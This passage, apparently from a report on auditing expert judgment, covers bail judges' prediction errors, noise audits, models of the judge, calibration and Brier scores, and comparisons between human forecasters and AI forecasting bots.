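Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the arrests from 2008 to 2013 that Kleinberg and colleagues had studied. The earlier study pooled the judges and so assumed that they all had the same aims. Rambachan and Ludwig tested each judge separately, which allowed judges to differ in their aims and private information. They chose the 25 judges with the most cases, who had each handled at least 5,000 and together handled 243,118.

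| The judge's aims may depend on | Judges who failed | Judges who failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The corrected figures are the ones to quote, because the correction accounts for the number of tests and keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Rambachan and Ludwig rebuilt the risk bands for each set of characteristics, so the rows don't compare exactly the same groups. This may be why more judges failed in the last row, even though their aims could vary more there.

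The third row is a partial answer to Stevenson and Doleac's objection. For five judges, no difference in leniency between defendants over 25 and those 25 or younger can explain the decisions. But the test used only those two age groups, so a judge who is much more lenient to 18-year-olds than to 24-year-olds could fail it without mispredicting, particularly if the 18-year-olds are also riskier.

The judges may also have been trying to prevent crime, which New York law didn't require them to consider. When Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for judges weighing missed court dates, nonviolent rearrests and violent rearrests separately, at least 20% of judges still failed the test. When the researchers counted a missed date or any rearrest as one outcome, at least 64% failed. Some decisions could still reflect a judge's wish to protect a particular victim, since neither analysis treats domestic violence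 separately.

For every judge who failed before correction, the largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and for at least three-quarters of these judges it involved Black defendants. No judge failed when Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle six bands. But that isn't strong evidence that judges predict well in the middle, because risk differs less there and the test can detect only large errors.

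The judges seem to have under-reacted to differences in risk. Wherever the data were informative enough to tell, their decisions implied a smaller difference between the riskiest and safest bands than the true one. For example, suppose 80% of defendants in the riskiest band and 20% in the safest would miss court. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a 16-fold difference. A judge who acts as if the risks were 67% and 33% treats the difference in odds as only 4-fold. Rambachan suggests inattention as a possible cause of the under-reaction but doesn't test it.

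For the median judge among those who failed before correction, 31% of decisions were in groups that no consistent aims could explain. The figure was 24% when aims could depend on the charge instead of age. The calculation counts every case in any group that doesn't fit, so it doesn't mean that 31% of the decisions were wrong.

### Whether a statistical rule would have done better

Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The result depended on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back to court, compared with releasing someone who misses it. When the first was treated as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as the second, the rule did the same as the judges or worse. For most other values it did better.

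Those costs correspond to jailing defendants whose risk is above a threshold between 23% and 44%. In this range the rule's release rate was closest to the judges'. Rambachan thinks the judges' aims may have been close enough to the policymaker's, and their private information useful enough, to outweigh their mistakes. In his 2022 draft, replacing the judges entirely lowered welfare by up to 25% for some costs. Replacing them only in the two lowest and two highest risk bands never lowered welfare, and raised it by up to 20%. These estimates are cautious because they compare the lower end of the plausible range for each policy. No court tried either rule.

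### After the 2019 reforms

Rambachan and Ludwig caution that New York's 2019 reforms significantly changed when judges can set bail, and they leave open whether their results still hold. The reforms took effect in January 2020 and ended cash bail for thousands of defendants, so judges now make a different set of decisions.

The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's risk tool recommended unconditional release for 79% of people facing violent felony charges, and judges followed that recommendation 30% of the time. Judges set bail or ordered detention for 44% of the Black defendants whom the tool recommended for release, 39% of the Hispanic ones and 29% of the white ones. The Data Collaborative links these racial gaps to judges overrating risk factors such as earlier convictions.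 Comparing judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations can't by itself show that they overrate these factors, because judges may treat a serious charge or an earlier conviction as a reason for strictness regardless of the risk of a missed court date.

### Asking experts what they believe

An auditor who can reach the experts can also separate beliefs from aims by asking about the beliefs directly. Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer (2023), in *Prediction Mistakes in the Criminal Justice System*, asked 162 North Carolina prosecutors how often defendants of different ages and with longer or shorter criminal records were rearrested for violence within five years of leaving prison. They then linked the answers to 104,039 of the prosecutors' cases.

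The prosecutors underestimated by a factor of two how steeply violent rearrest falls with age, and overestimated by a factor of four how well a criminal record predicts it. Those who overrated criminal records more than their colleagues did also incarcerated relatively more people with long records.

This approach also assumes that a prosecutor's unusual beliefs about a group are unrelated to any wish to punish that group. The assumption could fail if, for example, a prosecutor's dislike of repeat offenders led them to overestimate how dangerous those offenders are. Harrington and colleagues found no systematic link between prosecutors' beliefs and their politics or demographics, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence for the assumption. They also gave prosecutors invented cases with randomly chosen defendant ages, and the prosecutors' beliefs about age predicted the sentences they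 preferred.

Prosecutors' leniency toward young defendants was partly a mistake and partly a choice. Correcting their beliefs would narrow the gap in incarceration rates between defendants over 50 and those under 20 by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. Older defendants would still go to prison at higher rates, probably because prosecutors think prison does more harm to the young. In the 2023 draft, replacing a prosecutor from the least accurate fifth with one from the most accurate fifth would cut violent rearrests by 8.5% and incarceration by 5.4%. The 2026 published version confirms that prosecutors with more accurate beliefs had less of both in their cases.

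## Measuring inconsistency between and within experts

The North Carolina prosecutors held different beliefs about the same kinds of defendants, so a defendant's sentence depended partly on which prosecutor handled the case. An auditor can measure this variation, called noise, without outcome data. Determining which of the differing judgments were wrong requires outcome data and usually a reference model.

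### Three kinds of noise

Level noise is the difference between experts' average judgments. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the idea to cancer radiotherapy, gives the example of an oncologist who consistently draws larger tumor outlines than a colleague. Two oncologists may also draw equally large outlines on average but respond differently to particular kinds of tumor, which is pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation in one expert's judgments of the same case at different times, for instance because of fatigue or time pressure. It counts as part of pattern noise because the two can't be separated with only one round of judgments.

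Suppose three doctors estimate the risk of a heart attack, in percent, for the same three patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 9 | 13 | 26 | 16 |
| Doctor B | 7 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| Doctor C | 14 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The doctors' averages of 16, 20 and 24 have a variance of 10.7, which is the level noise squared. If level were the only difference, Doctor A would be 4 points below the average for every patient. In fact A is 1 point below it for Patient 1 and 7 below for Patient 2. Such leftovers have a variance of 6, the pattern noise squared. The two add up to the average variance of the estimates for each patient:

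system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², or 16.7 = 10.7 + 6.

The split matters because each part needs a different remedy. A hospital could correct Doctor C's high level by telling C about it, but that would not correct the doctors' different reactions to Patient 2.

Noise adds to error in the same way as bias, which is the average error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a patient's true risk is 10%, and four experts estimate it at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%. Their average is 15%, so the bias is 5 points. The estimates lie 10, 5, 5 and 10 points from that average, so their variance, which measures the noise, is 62.5. The errors are −5, 0, 10 and 15 points, and the mean squared error is 87.5, which equals the squared bias of 25 plus the variance of 62.5. Subtracting 5 points from every estimate would remove the bias and leave a mean squared error of 62.5. Having all four experts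 say 15% would remove the noise and leave a mean squared error of 25, with every estimate 5 points too high.

An auditor sees whether the patient had a heart attack, but never the true risk. Scoring the four estimates against that outcome would add 900 to the expected squared error (10 × 90, in squared percentage points), because even a perfect forecaster can't tell which patients with a 10% risk will have a heart attack. Noise can therefore be a small share of the total error and still be most of the avoidable error.

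### Running a noise audit

In a noise audit, many experts judge the same cases independently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article for managers, describes audits at two financial firms. The firms' managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other put a dollar value on two to four cases each. They all took part on the same day so that word couldn't spread, and none knew that the study was about consistency.

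For each pair of people, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. If one person says $600 and another $1,000, the result is $400 / $800, or 50%. They then averaged the results over all pairs. Executives had expected 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Professionals with at least five years on the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

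Kahneman later wrote a book, also called *Noise*, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Its best-known example is an audit of an insurance company. The median difference between two underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, the gap between quotes of $725 and $1,275, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters valuing the same claim, it was 43%. When the three authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%.

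Noise audits may understate the noise in experts' ordinary work, because people who spend half a day on a few files may take more care than usual. The written files also leave out what experts would learn by meeting the patient or phoning the customer. And some of the disagreement may be about aims. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. That difference is unfair to defendants, but it doesn't show that the judges predicted reoffending differently, since some may believe in longer sentences.

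To measure occasion noise, an auditor gives the same expert the same case twice. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists rated the severity of biopsies on two occasions, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61. Without repeat judgments, an auditor may be unable to explain much of the disagreement they find. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of how physicians graded health advice from chatbots, left 81.8% of the variation in grades unexplained. It couldn't establish how much of this came from physicians' stable views of particular cases and how much from physicians changing their minds, and it recommends repeat judgments as the next step.

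An auditor should wait some weeks before showing an expert the same case again, and mix the old cases with new ones, because an expert who remembers the first answer will tend to repeat it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) puts occasion noise at a minimum of 20% of a person's own error when the second guess follows immediately, and 49% when it comes three weeks later.

Asking experts to judge the same cases twice takes up their time, but disagreement between experts can help identify which cases to repeat. Suppose every expert has the same probability *P* of diagnosing a certain case correctly each time they see it. One expert's two diagnoses will then differ with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*), which is 18% when *P* is 0.9 and 50% when *P* is 0.5. Two different experts will disagree equally often. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*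 tested predictions of this kind on mammograms and spine X-rays that diagnosticians had read twice, and found that individuals' inconsistency was related to disagreement between experts. Real experts aren't all alike, however, and if they disagree with each other more often than with themselves, the excess comes from stable differences between them.

### What a reference model adds

In ordinary work, experts rarely judge the same cases, so their decisions differ partly because their cases differ. A reference model lets the auditor compare experts on cases of similar risk. For example, if a hospital's doctors usually admit 10% of the patients the model classes as low-risk and 60% of those it classes as high-risk, the auditor can compare each doctor's admission rates with these.

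| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Admissions expected | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 800 | 200 | 200 | 260 |
| Doctor B | 400 | 600 | 400 | 380 |

Judged by their patients' records, Doctor A admitted 60 more patients than colleagues would have and Doctor B admitted 20 fewer, although B's higher admission rate (38% versus 26%) makes B look more cautious. Chance typically shifts such totals by 11 to 13 patients, so it could plausibly explain B's shortfall but is unlikely to explain A's surplus. The comparison accounts only for the facts in the record, so A may still be right if A's patients are sicker than their files suggest.

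The model also helps auditors identify which disagreements matter. In the earlier hypothetical example, a heart test cost $3,000 and treating a blockage was worth $100,000, so the testing threshold was 3%. If half of the doctors test patients with a 3% risk and half don't, the disagreement costs nothing on average, because testing and not testing are equally good. If they split the same way over patients with a 20% risk, each skipped test loses an average of 0.20 × $100,000 − $3,000 = $17,000. A noise audit would give both groups of patients the same score. With the model, auditors can examine the high-risk group first, then use recorded outcomes to check whether its risk was near 20%.

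Scoring is harder when the recorded outcome is itself someone's opinion. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in people's answers changed the measured performance of both humans and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. Noise in pathologists' diagnoses can likewise change radiologists' scores when those diagnoses are used as the outcome.

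### A model of the judge

An auditor can also compare each expert with a formula built from that expert's own past judgments. The auditor finds the weights on the recorded facts that best reproduce those judgments, then applies the weights to every case. This formula, a model of the judge, uses no outcome data and weighs the facts the same way every time.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with models built from their own judgments. Each psychologist had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model, and 86% of the psychologists were less accurate than their own models. When Goldberg built the models from about a tenth of the cases and tested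 them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

A model can beat its own source because random variation in a person's judgments has nothing to do with the outcome and so only weakens the correlation. Let *r*<sub>m</sub> be the accuracy of the model, *R* the correlation between the model and the psychologist's actual ratings, and *u* the accuracy that the psychologist gains from anything the formula misses, such as a telling combination of scores. Then

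accuracy of the psychologist = *r*<sub>m</sub> × *R* + *u*.

In Goldberg's data, *R* was 0.77 for the typical psychologist. Inconsistency therefore lowered accuracy from the model's 0.31 to about 0.24, and the psychologists' subtler reasoning added back nearly 0.05, which gives their actual 0.28 after rounding. A model of the judge is more accurate than the judge whenever the loss from inconsistency exceeds the gain from subtler reasoning. The loss did not exceed the gain at two of the seven hospitals and clinics. The difference was negligible at one of them, but at the other the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the model 0.13.

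*R* also gives a rough upper limit on occasion noise when there are no repeat judgments. With an *R* of 0.77, the formula accounted for 59% (0.77²) of the variation in a typical psychologist's ratings, so occasion noise can't have been much more than the other 41%. This works only because the psychologists had only the questionnaire scores. In an emergency department, the unexplained variation would also reflect information that the doctor had and the model lacked.

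Consistency only partly explains these results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random or equal but had the right sign, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. The table gives correlations with the true answer.

| What people predicted | People | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights |
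|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges always beat the judges, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than both. If the judges had been applying a good policy inconsistently, the weights in their models should have beaten random ones. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and poor at combining them. Comparing an expert's model with equal weights, as well as with the expert, is therefore useful to an auditor. An expert whose model does no better than equal weights probably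 knows which facts matter but not how much weight each deserves.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of experts outperform the experts themselves. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat their loan officers. A badly built formula can make an expert look better than a fair comparison would. Dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities gave 80% correct predictions, better than either the loan officers or the models of them.

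A model fitted to an expert's own judgments removes noise but keeps bias. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if experts share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgments will also weight that information wrongly. So when such a model beats the experts, as it did in the New York bail study, that doesn't show that their usual practice was sound.

### Skill and preference among radiologists

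Experts may decide similar cases differently because they vary in preference (how cautious they are) or in skill (how well they can tell the cases apart). Suppose three radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 similar patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia.

| | Diagnoses of pneumonia | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Radiologist B | 120 | 45 | 75 | 5 |
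| Radiologist C | 120 | 35 | 85 | 15 |

B may be as skilled as A but more cautious, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Caution can't explain the difference between A and C, because C has more false alarms and more misses than A. C must be worse at telling which patients are ill.

B and C diagnose pneumonia equally often, so an auditor can't tell them apart by their diagnosis rates alone. The auditor also needs to count misses, for example by finding patients who left without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia a few days later. B's and C's patients must also be similar, which is most plausible when a rota assigns the X-rays.

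David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu made this kind of comparison on more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, reports that radiologists' skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, leaving about a fifth for everything else, including preference. The figure doesn't cover how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, where caution may play a larger part.

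The distinction changes what a hospital should do. A radiologist who often can't tell whether a patient has pneumonia, and who thinks a missed case is worse than a false alarm, has good reason to diagnose the doubtful cases. Limiting C to 80 diagnoses would cut false alarms but would probably add to C's 15 misses. Training would be a better remedy. The result is also a reason for caution about comparisons between lenient and strict decision-makers, which usually assume that both are equally skilled.

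### Ranking experts when few outcomes are known

An auditor often knows the right answer for only a few cases. If a hospital has checked 200 diagnoses by 40 doctors, it has about five per doctor, far too few to rank them. But it can use all 200 to estimate how accurate the doctors are as a group, then use each doctor's agreement with the group to help rank them.

Suppose that an auditor trains a model on colleagues' decisions and uses it to predict what they would have decided in each of one doctor's cases. The predictions are right with probability *q*, which the auditor estimates from the 200 checked cases. The doctor is right with an unknown probability *p*. For yes-or-no decisions, if the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

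agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so *p* = (agreement + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1).

If the predictions are right 80% of the time (*q* = 80%), a doctor who agrees with them in 68% of cases is right in 80% of cases, and one who agrees in 56% is right in 60%.

*A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, *Management Science*, 2025) presents a more elaborate method for the same problem. The method combines many past decisions with a few known answers, and it doesn't need experts to have judged the same cases. According to *Picking the Right Doctor?*, an article from Saar-Tsechansky's business school, Texas McCombs, the researchers tested it on sales tax audits, people's judgments of whether film reviews were favorable, and medical diagnoses. It matched or beat every rival method, with errors up to 95% lower, and estimated misdiagnosis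 rates 41% more accurately than another algorithm. Saar-Tsechansky cautions that accuracy may vary across settings. *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?*, which she and Geva published in 2021, addresses the harder problem of ranking experts from past decisions without any known answers.

A simpler method works when experts have judged the same cases. The formula above implies that, as long as *q* is over 50%, the more accurate of two experts will agree more often with the others, so an auditor can rank them without knowing *q*. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, checked this against known answers:

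- 101 radiologists reading 155 mammograms, where the correlation between accuracy and average agreement with the others was 0.56
- 40 dermatologists judging 108 images of skin lesions, with a correlation of 0.83
- 90 forecasters predicting 94 geopolitical events, with a correlation of 0.84
- 99 people answering 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger, also with a correlation of 0.84.

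Good performers made similar judgments, while poor performers made many different errors. The half who agreed most with their peers on a small number of cases did well above average on new ones. For the two medical tasks, Kurvers and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on sick and healthy patients. Under ordinary accuracy, a doctor who called everyone healthy would score 95% if 5% of patients were ill.

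### When everyone shares the error

Kurvers and colleagues found no link between high agreement and high accuracy on cases where most experts are wrong. They acknowledge that agreement can also fail as a guide to accuracy overall, even when the experts are right more often than not.

Suppose ten doctors each judge the same 100 patients, 20 of whom have unusual symptoms. Nine doctors misjudge all 20 in the same way and are right about the other 80. The tenth gets all 100 right. The nine always agree with each other, while the tenth agrees with each of them on only 80 patients, so ranking the doctors by agreement puts the best one last. A noise audit would have the same problem, because the only disagreement it found would come from the doctor who was right.

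A few known outcomes can reveal that experts' mistakes aren't independent. If the auditor puts 80% for *q* in the formula, two doctors who always agree appear to be right 133% of the time, which is impossible and means that their mistakes aren't independent. The auditor will see this only if the checked cases include some on which the experts agreed. Hospitals tend to review the cases that experts argued about, but a random sample of all cases is better for finding shared errors.

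A reference model trained on outcomes can also find errors that experts share, because it doesn't learn from their opinions. The emergency doctors who gave too much weight to chest pain may well have agreed with one another, so only test results and patients' later heart attacks could show that they were wrong.

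## Measuring overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, an auditor needs experts to state probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. Their decisions alone don't reveal overconfidence, since a doctor who puts a patient's risk of a blocked artery at 5% and one who puts it at 60% may both order a heart test.

An auditor can't reconstruct the probabilities experts gave by asking them later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts. According to Collins's *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, many of the experts later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

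### Collecting the probabilities

The easiest method is to add one box to a form that the expert already fills in. A doctor ordering a chest X-ray, for example, can also enter the chance, from 0 to 100, that the patient has pneumonia. If doing this for every order is too much work, the auditor can request it for a random fifth of them. Letting doctors choose when to answer could bias the sample, because they might skip the patients they were unsure about.

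Measuring overconfidence requires forecasts stated as numerical probabilities. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. Each question also needs a definite event and a deadline. Otherwise, forecasters can say that the event nearly happened or that it still will.

The probability scale has to be fine enough for the decision. Tetlock's experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Each point stands for 10%, so whole points are too coarse to express a risk as low as the 2% limit for heart testing.

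When experts estimate a quantity, the auditor can ask for a range. In The New Yorker, Don Moore, who worked with Tetlock, describes a study in which people gave ranges that should have contained the return on the S&P 500 80% of the time but did so less than a third of the time.

### Scoring them

Suppose a doctor gives each of 200 patients a 90% chance of pneumonia, and 140 of them (70%) turn out to have it. Chance can't plausibly explain the 20-point gap, since a well-calibrated doctor's results on that many patients would typically differ from 90% by only about 2 points. With ten patients, though, seven or fewer would have pneumonia about 7% of the time even if the doctor were well calibrated.

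The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Each of the 140 patients with pneumonia adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each of the 60 without it adds 0.9² = 0.81. The average is 0.25, which is what the doctor would have scored by saying 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between the doctor's 90% and the observed 70%.

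The score also depends on how well the doctor can tell patients apart. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (2023) splits it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the expert separates events from non-events. Uncertainty is the score an expert would get by assigning every case the overall event rate, and it is the same for everyone who judges the same cases.

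Three hypothetical doctors each judge the same 200 patients, 60 of whom are ill. Doctor A can't tell the ill patients from the healthy ones. Doctors B and C both sort the patients into a lower-risk group of 100, of whom 10 are ill, and a higher-risk group of 100, of whom 50 are ill.

| | Says for the safer 100 | Says for the riskier 100 | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
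| Doctor A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Doctor B | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Doctor C | 0% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

C is as good as B at recognizing who is ill, but scores worse than A, whose predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing whom to treat. C would match B by saying 10% instead of 0% and 50% instead of 80%. Adjusting A's probabilities in this way wouldn't help, because A needs to learn more about the disease.

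A reliability curve shows calibration at every level of confidence. The auditor plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated expert's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident expert's curve is flatter. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools that predict surgical complications, gives the example of predictions near 100% where the event happens 75% of the time, and near 0% where it happens 25% of the time. A curve steeper than the diagonal means that the probabilities are not extreme enough. New York's judges seemed to underreact to differences in risk in this way.

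Auditors have traditionally drawn the calibration curve by grouping similar probabilities, but its shape can change with the choice of groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) replaces that choice with a rule. The rule starts from the observed frequency at each stated probability and merges neighbors wherever the frequency would fall as the stated probability rises. If 11 of 20 events happen at a stated 60% but only 10 of 20 at 70%, the rule merges them into 21 of 40, or 52.5%. This makes sense as long as events the expert calls more likely are in fact at least as likely.

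### What the reference model adds

The doctor who said 90% for 200 patients was overconfident on average, but the average doesn't show for which patients. Suppose a well-calibrated reference model, using only the patients' records, gave 100 of them a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other 100, the harder cases, a 50% chance. If 90 patients in the first group and 50 in the second had pneumonia, the doctor's 90% was right for the first group and 40 points too high for the second.

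The model's Brier score would be 0.17, against the doctor's 0.25. Half of that 0.08 difference would disappear if the doctor said 70% for every patient. To remove the other half, the doctor would have to recognize which cases are hard. If the model had put all 200 patients at about 70%, there would be no way to tell easier cases from harder ones using the records, and the doctor's only visible fault would be claiming too much certainty.

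The model also makes Brier scores comparable between experts whose cases differ. If 5% of a doctor's patients are ill, saying 5% every time scores about 0.05. If half of a colleague's patients are ill, saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Neither doctor has distinguished between patients, so the difference in their scores does not reflect skill. The auditor should compare each doctor's score with the model's score on the same patients. A doctor with information the model lacks could still score better than the model.

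This method fails if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of pneumonia for patients whose actual chance is 90%. A doctor who correctly estimates 90% will then look overconfident by 20 points.

*External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry on Venous Thromboembolism bleeding risk score* tested a bleeding risk score at a Japanese hospital and found that it predicted 1.69 times as many bleeds as occurred. If a group of patients had a true bleeding risk of 10%, a model with that error would predict about 17%, and a doctor who correctly said 10% would seem too sure that the patients were safe. The score's predictions were also too extreme, which can make an overconfident expert look reasonable.

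Auditors can't assume that someone has already checked the reference model's calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for heart surgery, reports that studies of medical machine learning omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. If the model fails a calibration check, the auditor should correct it using separate cases before scoring any expert against it.

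### Doctors' estimates before and after a test

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary care practitioners to estimate the chance of disease in four written cases before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Just over half were residents (doctors still in training). A panel of physicians then worked out the right answers from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the range supported by evidence in brackets.

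| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, 35, with fever and cough: pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Woman, 45, no symptoms: breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Woman, 43, atypical chest pain: poor blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Man, 65, foul-smelling urine, no pain: urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

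Every median estimate was too high, but not all of them were overconfident. A doctor who puts a healthy woman's chance of breast cancer at 5% has overestimated her risk but is underconfident that she is healthy. This kind of error puts the whole reliability curve below the diagonal instead of flattening it. The 95% estimate for pneumonia after a positive X-ray is both too high and overconfident.

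Morgan and colleagues also separated poor starting estimates from poor use of the test result. To measure how much weight each person gave the test, they converted the person's probabilities to odds and divided the odds after the test by the odds before it. For a positive stress test, the typical weight was 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a urine culture, it was 9, which is correct.

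They concluded that most of the overestimation overall came from starting too high, but the chest pain case looks different because the doctors' bigger mistake was reading too much into the stress test. Starting from 10% and giving the test its proper weight would lead to about 23%. Starting from 4.4%, the top of the evidence range, and keeping the doctors' weight of 21 would lead to about 49%.

The largest error came on a question without any clinical detail. In it, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and one of them will be ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a later study of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found that they also overestimated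 the risk in all six clinical scenarios and gave the same 95% answer to a similar hypothetical question.

The survey included no real patients or outcomes, so it can't show how these doctors estimate risk in a clinic. Many worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker. One participant objected that estimating probability "isn't how you do medicine", and an estimate made only for a survey may have little influence on treatment. Still, 78.1% said they would treat the woman with chest pain for heart disease after a positive test, though her actual chance of having it was at most 11%.

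### Political experts and simple rules

Tetlock's study compared experts' predictions with real outcomes. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that it covered 284 experts and 28,000 predictions. Typical participants had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but only slightly better than someone who gave each of the three possible outcomes the same probability.

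The experts' clearest fault was their certainty. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (The Atlantic, 2019) that events they called impossible happened 15% of the time, and that more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not happen. A sure thing that fails adds 1 to the total Brier score, while a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whatever happens, so the experts would have scored better on their sure things by saying 50%.

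Tetlock found that the average expert predicted slightly worse than rules that assume the recent past will continue. In *About this Issue* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that formal statistical models beat everyone. They also describe two kinds of expert. "Hedgehogs" explained everything with one big idea and were far more likely to call an event certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many sources and predicted better. By Collins's account, hedgehogs also changed their minds less after surprises, moving about 19% as far as the evidence required, compared with about 59% for foxes.

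In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins attributes to the economist Bryan Caplan the objection that the questions were hard. That could explain the experts' poor accuracy but not their overconfidence, because someone unsure which of three outcomes will happen can give each a 33% probability. The statistical models also did better on the same questions, so the experts had missed something predictable.

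The experts also had little incentive to be careful, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get their cooperation and nobody won or lost. From 2011, forecasters in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community knew that their Brier scores counted. Tetlock and colleagues report that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters, whose calibration is among the best of any profession. The team also recruited, trained and selected its forecasters, so scoring may not be the main reason. But an auditor who tells experts that their probabilities will count may well find less overconfidence than they show in ordinary work.

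### Fields with no training data

Tetlock could use simple rules because growth rates and election results have long histories, but many expert forecasts concern events that don't. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock) describes geopolitics as hard to model because its data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past events count as similar. A foreign ministry worried about a ceasefire can't train a model on thousands of similar ones, but it can give the question to a general forecasting system, which uses language models to search the news and estimate a probability.

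The best evidence on whether such systems are good enough comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets the same questions for ten professional forecasters and for AI bots. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, the two sides shared 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose ten bots by their results on other questions and combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season, in points per question on Metaculus's own scoring scale:

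| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

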